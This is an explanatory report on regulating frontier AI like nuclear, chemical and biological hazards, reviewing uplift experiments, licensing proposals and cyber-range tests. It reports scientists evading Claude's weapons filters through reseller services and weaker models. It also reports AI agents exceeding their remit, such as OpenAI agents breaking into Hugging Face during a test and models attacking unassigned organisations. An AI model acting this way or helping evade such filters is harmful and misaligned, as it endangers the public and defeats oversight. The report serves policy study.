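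The framework borrows its hazard scale from nuclear and biological safety regimes but does not include a licence. The scale draws on the Department of Energy's nuclear categories, which apply to the department's own facilities, and on the biosafety levels, which are guidance, not law.

An opinion article published in October 2026 by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that Congress should forbid frontier developers to sell shares to the public without a federal licence. It reasons that the law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested on the assumption that someone insures, regulates or compensates for the harm a company does to others. No company could compensate for a catastrophe, which is the judgment-proof problem on a very large scale. To get a licence, developers would need independent evaluation before release, insurance and a compensation fund, and an authority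 could halt training regardless of the developer's contracts.

The article responded to Anthropic's planned share offering, which could raise more than $100 billion. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel, and the author fears that shareholders would resist any pause. That may be a good reason for Congress to act before the sale, but a share offering is a poor measure of hazard because a developer that stays private can train the same model.

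Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed the strictest limits. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 he called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In September he and Representative Greg Casar had announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their definition covers systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance and systems capable enough to dominate people. The closest precedent among the hazard regimes is the ban on chemical weapons, which still allows small amounts for research.

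Some of the people who make the parity argument run companies that the rules would bind. President Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. AI company leaders may support regulation because it would bind their competitors too. Phillips quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who wrote on 30 November that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They said shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind.

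Anthropic also has an interest in which rules Congress chooses. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. A company that warns of its product's dangers also tells investors how powerful the product is. On the other hand, the framework behind the draft would exempt small competitors. It applies to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic also says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which presumably costs it money. None of this shows whether the companies' warnings are true, so evidence from people without a stake in the answer is especially valuable.

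### Whether similar hazards deserve similar rules

The rules for an existing hazard may be too strict or too lax, and regulating AI the same way would repeat the mistake. Since the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapsed in 2023, an American site with a large stock of chlorine has not had to follow a security plan under that programme. Under equal treatment, AI companies would not need a security plan either. The Toxic Substances Control Act let older chemicals stay in use without a safety review, and an equivalent rule for AI would exempt every model already on the market.

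A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the National Security Agency review powerful AI models before release. But according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would repeat a mistake that Congress has already corrected twice. Drug law worked in much the same way until 1962, and chemical law until 2016.

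Amodei takes drug regulation as one of his models for regulating AI, but he thinks it could be too strict. He writes that a medicine typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work or aren't safe. He expects AI to produce many more and better medicines, and he wants agencies to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests and trials. He may be right, but if so, the strictness of drug regulation is a doubtful standard for AI.

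Existing hazard laws also differ in strictness, so AI regulation has no single level to copy. Seveso III applies to much smaller amounts of phosgene than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and both thresholds may be sensible because the two laws guard against different dangers. Regulators also consider a hazard's uses, which is why chlorine is not on the convention's schedules. A frontier model has far more uses than chlorine, so heavy restrictions on it could sacrifice more benefits even if it were equally hazardous.

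Supporters can reply that parity means applying the same test, not the same rules. If a government makes a reactor company prove safety in advance but lets the developer of an equally dangerous model decide for itself, the government should be able to explain why. This version of the principle is much easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion because the government might have a good explanation. For example, the reactor rules might be excessive, or the model's benefits might be much greater.

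### What would show that models can do comparable harm

The evidence a supporter needs depends on which hazard they compare AI to. A faulty aircraft design may kill hundreds of people, while an engineered epidemic could kill millions. Someone who wants aircraft-style rules for AI therefore has less to prove than someone who compares models to nuclear weapons material. Baker Botts observed in early November 2026 that, according to incident reports from leading AI companies, no AI incident had yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

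The case for regulating AI as a weapons hazard depends on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. Supporters would therefore have to show uplift, meaning that people do better at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent adds little if the same explanation is in a library. A model would also have to help at the stage where most attackers fail, which may be buying the ingredients or handling them safely.

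The same applies to cyberattacks, except that a model can carry out much of the attack itself and defenders can use models to find and repair weaknesses first. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks because in biology the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender.

Claims about loss of control require different evidence. Supporters would have to show that a model can act against its operators' intentions in real conditions, that the operators may fail to notice or stop it, and that it could do severe damage before they stopped it. Misbehavior in a laboratory test is relevant, but how much it proves depends on how closely the test resembles ordinary use.

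In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do. They also thought fear of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

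They were writing in June 2023, and Amodei agrees that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. But he believes that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 model, has since shown a real danger to computer security. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they seem to about what the evidence showed in 2023, and tests of newer models can settle part of their remaining disagreement.

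Predictions by company heads cannot replace such tests. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, expects such an estimate to come with reasons and a statement of uncertainty, which a percentage alone does not provide.

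Supporters answer that waiting for proof could mean waiting for the disaster. The Common Dreams article cites the licences that Congress required for private reactors in 1954. But Congress already knew what a nuclear explosion could do, while the scale of the harm AI could cause is disputed.

### How weak the existing rules are

American federal rules on frontier models are far weaker than those on reactors or new medicines. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licences or permits. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits.

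Some states require more. According to *United States*, the lawyer Tam's summary of these rules, since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws is nearly as strict as the rule for medicines, which companies can't sell without FDA approval.

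General law still applies to AI companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by agents it had made, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Someone who uses a model to grow anthrax also breaks the select agent rules, just as they would if they had learned the method from a book. An opponent of new rules can therefore argue that the law should control the dangerous material and not the source of the advice.

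This works only if the other controls are sound, and gaps in DNA order screening suggest that some are not. Stricter screening might reduce the risk from AI at a lower cost than licensing AI models, but it would do nothing about cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

The common quip that AI is less regulated than sandwiches compares the number of rules, which is a poor measure of whether they fit the danger. Sandwich shops must satisfy hygiene inspectors, and food rules are detailed partly because many small kitchens can make people ill in ways that inspectors understand well.

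### How a model differs from a dangerous substance

Even if all three premises are true, tighter rules will help only if they work on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and its history. Their usual reasons for the comparison are that both technologies can do great good and great harm, came out of scientific breakthroughs, and affect the balance of power between states. They also acknowledge large differences: AI is software, it is advancing faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

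Hatz's review covers only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so it shows how people use the comparison but not how many experts reject it. She concludes that the comparison can be useful even where nuclear rules would not work. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for instance, offers a lesson about diplomacy that a country could use without regulating AI models like reactors. The plan would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. One of the works blames its failure on Soviet suspicion that it would make American dominance permanent, and warns that an AI agreement with the same flaw would probably meet the same resistance.

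Afina and Lewis explain why nuclear inspection would be hard to copy for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI has no such ingredient, and people use it throughout society. But their criticism concerns international inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. For AI products they suggest a regulator like the FDA, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. Amodei proposed much the same three years later. The Chatham House critique therefore counts against the nuclear version of the parity argument but supports the version based on medicines.

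A frontier model is also general-purpose. It may help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, sometimes with the same answer. Much of the danger therefore depends on the user, as it does with chlorine. The select agent programme deals with this through FBI checks on laboratory staff. Millions of chatbot users would be much harder to check, but a developer could reserve its most dangerous functions for customers it has checked.

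Copying a model costs almost nothing. Amazon released Ergo, a model with published weights, in December 2026. Phillips reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they would take up about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Someone who stole a model of this size would still need powerful chips to run it, and many more to run it for thousands of people at once. Models are more like pathogens than uranium in how easily they can be copied, because one vial of a pathogen can be used to produce any number of others.

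Models are also hard to detect. Large data centres are easy to find, but an inspector outside the building cannot tell whether the machines are training a dangerous model or streaming films.

### Which tools would still work

Nuclear safeguards and Seveso III rely heavily on counting material, which mostly fails for AI. Two tonnes of chlorine can do more damage than one, but a second copy of a model adds little danger if the first is already in the wrong hands. Counting also reveals when plutonium has been stolen, because some of it is missing, but it doesn't reveal when a model's weights have been stolen, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

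Chips are a partial exception. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and the most advanced come from a handful of factories. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty if they focused on hardware. But Sastry and colleagues, also in the review, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that published weights may undermine controls on hardware. A regulator can still measure the computing power used in training, as a 2025 Senate bill would, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Like the tonnage of a new chemical under REACH, this amount is a rough guide to which products to examine.

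Sealing a site has a similar weakness. A developer can guard its data centres and restrict access to the weights, and Amodei's proposal would require strong security of this kind. But the protection ends once a copy gets out, because police could never be sure they had found every copy of a file, whereas they can recover a stolen container of uranium.

Incident reporting carries over well to AI because it does not depend on any physical property of the hazard. Aviation regulators learn from faults that did not cause a crash, and AI regulators could learn from near misses in the same way. The difficulty is deciding what companies must report. In July 2026, during an internal test, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that came two days after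 OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would require companies to report only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems they offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

Graded safeguards can also be applied to AI, with some difficulty. The Department of Energy categorises its nuclear facilities as if most of the safety equipment had failed. The equivalent for AI would be to test a model without its trained refusals and then set safeguards according to what it can do. But physicists know how much plutonium is dangerous, while a test of a model may miss an ability that a user later discovers. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of requirements, developers could devote 95% of their compliance effort to things that matter very little, and the list could leave out some of the greatest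 risks. He says Anthropic has seen this problem in its own voluntary safety policy. A hazard scale would therefore need frequent revision, which is easier if an agency can change the tests without a new law.

Wasil and colleagues, in another of the works that Hatz reviews, would also adopt nuclear power's burden of proof, requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a set limit. AI developers have no way to show this as reliably as an aircraft manufacturer, who can calculate the load on a wing and then test the wing until it breaks. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Regulators who demanded the same standard of proof as for a wing might in effect ban frontier models, but accepting much weaker proof could make the requirement a formality.

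Independent inspection works for software as well as machinery if inspectors have the access they need. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised in September that such evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that there were not yet any standards for this kind of work.

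A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has legal powers and does not depend on the operator's goodwill. The November framework would put federal examiners in a similar position, which it compares to the Pentagon's practice of stationing its own staff in weapons factories. Private auditors are easier to recruit, but they need the companies' business. At a California hearing, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. CalMatters reports that an expert panel convened by California's governor has suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself. That would reduce the pressure, but government inspectors can struggle to understand the technology, as the FAA's staff did with the software of the 737 MAX, and frontier models are harder to understand.

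### Recalling a model with published weights

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to recall than any aircraft or medicine. The developer can switch it off for every customer at once, although that can't undo what they have already done with it. The bill that followed the Hugging Face breach would require large developers to keep the ability to switch their models off and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

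A developer loses the power to shut a model down once it has published the weights. Amazon can remove Ergo from its own servers, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. A duty to keep that power over copies on other people's machines would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Judging by Broadband Breakfast's account, the bill would probably not cover a newly published model anyway, because it applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

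Published model weights cannot be recalled, which is a serious problem for the comparison with medicines. The FDA can accept trials of limited size partly because it can withdraw a drug later. A regulator that discovers a danger after a model's weights are published can warn people, prosecute those who misuse the model and help others repair vulnerable computers, but the model remains available. The tests before release therefore have to be more reliable than those for a medicine to give the same protection.

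The staged launch that Afina and Lewis recommend could help. A developer might first offer a model to selected customers from its own servers, then to the public, and publish the weights only if no serious danger had appeared. Researchers and small companies that want to run and modify the model themselves would have to wait, and some dangers might take longer than the trial period to emerge. The wait would probably achieve very little for a model that performs no better than those already available for download.

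## Do current models help people make biological or chemical weapons?

Opponents of strict rules often say that current models lack dangerous capabilities. For biological and chemical weapons, this claim can mean that models cannot help at all, that they help no more than a search engine, or that they help with written tasks but not with laboratory work.

Afina and Lewis objected in June 2023 that hard evidence was missing, which came close to the strongest of these claims. But missing evidence does not prove that models can't help, and there were already signs that they could. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which, within an hour, chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody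 could tell whether the class would have done as well with an ordinary search.

### The experiments of 2024

In January 2024, OpenAI and the American research institute RAND each published an experiment comparing people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet. RAND asked small teams to plan an imaginary biological attack. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were, which means that chance could easily explain the gap between the groups. OpenAI gave similar planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

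These results were consistent with the claim that models help no more than a search engine. However, RAND's teams used public chatbots that refused some requests, so an attacker who got around the refusals might have learned more. OpenAI reduced this problem by providing a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests.

Both experiments are out of date because later models know far more biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, virologists scored 22.1% in their own specialities, while Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8%.

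### What beginners can do at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, make beginners better at biology tasks done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with a choice of leading 2025 models and sometimes with the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had a technical background but little experience of complex biology experiments, worked on longer tasks that involved programming.

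With models, the beginners' odds of answering correctly, meaning the number of right answers per wrong answer, were 4.16 times as high as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their share of right answers more than tripled, from about 5% to a little over 17%.

Zhang and colleagues could compare the beginners with experts on four of the eight sets of tasks, and the beginners with models did better on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with models scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for beginners without models. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The result therefore doesn't mean that beginners with models know more virology than experts.

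On most of the task sets where a comparison was possible, the best model working alone scored higher than the beginners who had models to help them. The beginners were evidently not using the models to full effect, and they may improve with practice. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, but this figure is weak evidence, since some participants may never have asked a question that a model would refuse.

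*ABC-Bench* (2026) is a newer test of AI agents that work without a human partner. The leading models matched or beat experts at tasks that combine biology with programming. Chan and colleagues list the tasks as designing pieces of DNA, writing instructions for laboratory robots, and getting an order past the checks that DNA companies run. In three laboratory experiments, a robot following instructions from a 2025 OpenAI model assembled the right DNA. The scores leave out questions that a model refused, so they measure what models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them.

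### What beginners can do in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public experiment on whether models help beginners with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

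The participants worked on five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed.

Before the experiment began, the researchers chose the number of people who completed the three central tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

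Other results were better for the models. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the people with models finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher with models. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, AI probably helps, but it could also lower the success rate by about a quarter or more than double it.

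*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. One more person in each group succeeded at the second attempt, bringing the totals to four and two, although the paper gives the total for the internet-only group as three.

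The model's group did better, but this is weak evidence that the model helped. If four of the ten people were going to succeed whatever they used, chance alone would put at least three of them in the model's group about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't measure what a beginner could do alone.

### Why four successes against five prove little

An experiment can easily miss a real effect when very few people succeed in either group, so Active Site's main result is weak evidence that models do not help beginners in the laboratory. Statisticians call an experiment's chance of detecting a real effect its power.

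In the group without models, 5 people succeeded and 71 failed. If models doubled the odds of success, there would be 10 successes for every 71 failures, so nine or ten of the 77 people with models should succeed. But luck often produces a gap as small as nine against five. Hong and colleagues calculate that their experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

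The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, or about 31 people compared with 14. A gap that large would have been hard to attribute to chance. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

The experiment's 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not make beginners five or ten times as likely to finish. A doubling remains possible, and it could matter if many people tried to build a weapon.

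If models made people more successful at such tasks, the risk of an attack would rise by a smaller factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of biology experts and people with strong forecasting records. They predicted that if a future experiment found that models made beginners five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An attacker also has to find materials, set up a laboratory and avoid the police, none of which the experiment covered. The forecasters had expected 27% of the people with models and 12% of those without to complete the central tasks, well above the actual figures, so their estimate of outbreak risk may also be too high.

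### How all these results can be right

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the Active Site experiment and the study by Zhang and colleagues the most rigorous attempts so far to replace theory about this risk with evidence. One found a large benefit and the other no clear benefit, but they measured different things. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, because answering a question about an experiment is a different skill from performing it.

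Suppose an attacker needs only a sound plan and the skill to carry it out. If 5 in 100 beginners can find a plan on the internet and 17 can with a model's help, the model multiplies the number of capable attackers by 3.4, even if it doesn't help with laboratory work. But if 90 in 100 would find a plan anyway, the model can increase the number of capable attackers by at most a ninth. Help with planning therefore adds most to the danger when attackers lack information.

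For example, in one set of tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the method, and models then brought no benefit. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper had already given participants most of the help a model could have given. They also made a mistake in the instructions for this test, so the result is only weak evidence.

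Beginners may also be unable to use the information a model can provide. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology tests in precise technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In their experiment, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could analyse pictures. But the people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells.

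Of the three versions of the counterargument, the claim that models help on paper but not in the laboratory best fits the evidence from 2025. Chan and colleagues took roughly this view in September 2026, writing that the benefit is real but mainly affects digital tasks. The laboratory half of the claim is too strong, however, because Active Site's results are compatible with a modest benefit there. The models Active Site tested are also old by now, and by early October 2026 nobody had published a similar laboratory experiment with 2026 models.

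### Can anyone put hands-on skill into words?

Much of the dispute about laboratory work concerns tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to explain, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a pathogen depends on tacit knowledge, a chatbot that can reproduce the contents of every textbook may still be little help to someone trying to learn the work.

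Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments overstate this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb, and argue that words can convey most of what such a project requires. They also questioned three 2024 models and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

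Brent and McKelvey tested the instructions but did not test whether a beginner could carry them out. RAND published their paper seven weeks before Active Site's results appeared, so they could not respond to those results.

Active Site's results partly support both sides. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and people with models ranked it above any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to show than to describe. But more than half of the people without models managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

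Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model can correct these errors of knowledge without improving the user's manual skills. Newer agents beat the typical expert at designing DNA pieces in *ABC-Bench*, so part of the obstacle that stopped Active Site's beginners may already be gone. Laboratory robots could remove more of it for attackers who can get access to one.

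### Beginners or trained scientists

Beginners are easier to recruit than experts, and there are far more of them, so a model that enabled beginners to make a pathogen would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. But a trained biologist has much less left to learn and may need help with only one or two steps.

The larger gain among biologists in OpenAI's 2024 experiment pointed in this direction, although it could have been chance. Anthropic has since tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving planning tasks to biologists with doctorates. The biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model's help, against 0.37 with the internet alone, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully workable. Anthropic ran this test on its own model, and the test covered only planning, not laboratory work.

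Chan and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on the user. Someone who has taken a university biology course can ask more precise questions than a beginner and judge the answers better. A specialist mostly gains speed. A government programme gains least in relative terms because it already has experts. But even a small improvement could matter more there, because the programme also has laboratories and money.

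A researcher who worked on the Active Site experiment, writing for the nonprofit METR (2026), wants researchers to start designing laboratory experiments with experts now. These will be harder to run, because it is difficult to recruit teams of experts, and to define success when the work is new.

### The scientists in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives some idea of who seeks this kind of help. It describes five cases in which working scientists used or tried to use Claude for research that could serve medicine or weapons. They gained access from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Some of the work belonged to state research programmes, and one project was meant for a military institute.

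Anthropic only partly succeeded in blocking scientists from using Claude for possible biological weapons work, although CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* emphasized its success. In one case, Anthropic's filter stopped requests for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The scientists had used a service that resold access to Claude. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the service's operator was back within days. The operator also used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse.

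A researcher who worked on bird flu used two older, weaker Claude models because the filters on the stronger ones would have blocked the requests. Anthropic believes those models helped mainly with routine data analysis and planning.

The other three cases concerned relatives of the smallpox virus, animal venoms and toxins, and Anthropic's filter did little to stop the work. One customer of another reselling service used Claude Opus 5 to write a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic says it built the filter to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It says a filter cannot distinguish an expert who wants a painkiller from one who wants a poison. It now wants to offer its most advanced biological functions only to users it has checked.

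These cases show that some trained scientists want to use frontier models for such work. Nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without the models, so we can't tell how much the models helped. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm or take the cases as evidence that an attack is imminent. It selected the cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical. It also withheld the names and countries, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check.

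### Models built for biology

AI systems other than chatbots could also help someone make a weapon. Some models learn from gene and protein sequences as chatbots learn from text, and scientists use them to design new sequences. Researchers used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues know of no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and then showing in the laboratory that it works.

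To cause an epidemic, a new virus would have to multiply in people, spread between them and withstand their immune systems. A model that can write a plausible genome may be poor at predicting whether the virus could do these things. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect people out of its training data for safety. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

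Chan and colleagues also cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools its reviewers considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Many such tools are much smaller than frontier models, so a law that applies only above a high threshold of computing power could miss them.

### Chemical weapons

The public evidence on chemical weapons is very thin. None of the experiments described so far tested whether a model helps anyone make one.

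The best-known demonstration involved a model for drug discovery, not a chatbot. Its users normally set it to avoid toxic molecules. When researchers reversed this setting, the model generated tens of thousands of possible poisons within hours, including both known weapons and new molecules. But a list of molecules is still far from a weapon, because someone has to obtain the ingredients and make the substance without being killed by it.

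In two other projects, ChemCrow and Coscientist, researchers connected GPT-4 to specialist software and laboratory robots, and the systems planned and carried out chemical reactions. The projects show that a model can direct chemical work if somebody supplies the equipment, but not how much it would help someone working at home with only what they can buy.

Findings about biological weapons are a poor guide to chemical ones, because a chemical attacker has to make the full amount needed, while a pathogen multiplies after release. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires governments to monitor many of the ingredients. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and a lot of money. Better advice might have made its weapon deadlier, but a group without those resources would need much more than advice.

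### What developers declare, and who has checked it

AI companies now classify some of their models as potentially dangerous in this field. OpenAI's "High" level is for models that could give meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI first applied this level in July 2025, to its ChatGPT agent. It called the decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

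Anthropic defines two levels of help that a model could give with chemical or biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. The safeguards it lists for CB-1 include filters, monitoring, access limits and protection of the model's weights. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not reached CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

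Both companies use a single classification for chemical and biological weapons. Most of the public evidence concerns biology, so a high rating is weak evidence of how much a model would help someone make chemical weapons.

These ratings often mean only that the company can no longer show that its models are safe, not that it has found them to be dangerous. METR's author explains that developers used to rule out serious danger by showing that their models did worse than experts in biology tests, but models now do better than experts in most of those tests. A laboratory experiment would be better evidence, but Active Site's cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. METR's author suggests running such experiments about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests.

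Outsiders have checked some of this evidence more than the rest. Active Site worked independently of the developers, registered its plan in advance and did not tell the people judging the results who had used a model. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the researchers consulted about the design but that had no authority over it. Zhang and colleagues work mostly at Scale AI, which sells services to AI developers, and at SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Both teams have published enough detail for others to criticise their methods, but nobody has yet repeated either experiment. Readers have to rely largely on Anthropic's own word for its tests with biologists and its account of the five cases.

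CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that US officials finished the rules for their voluntary early-access scheme by the start of August 2026 but kept them confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the reviews or say which companies took part.

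## Do current models pose dangers through cyberattack and loss of control?

Evidence on cyberattacks is more direct than evidence on biological weapons because researchers can watch a model attempt an entire attack on computers they own. It has also changed faster. In April 2026, the strongest model sometimes took over a small, weakly defended test network. By December, two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed.

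The evidence on loss of control comes mainly from accidents in which models attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Several of these accidents happened during such tests.

### What a network range measures

Testers often give models isolated puzzles, each with a weakness to find and exploit, but a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, therefore builds "cyber ranges". These are simulated company networks in which a model has to get from a starting point to a goal, such as control of the whole network.

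A cyber range is harder than a puzzle because an attack on it has many steps, and failing at one can end the attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. A model that succeeds at 96% of steps will finish about 27% of its attacks, while one that succeeds at 98% will finish about 52%. A small gain in per-step reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

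AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step cyber range that would take a person about 20 hours. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead about one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second range, modelled on industrial equipment, that no model had completed before.

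AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the growth is much more certain than its speed.

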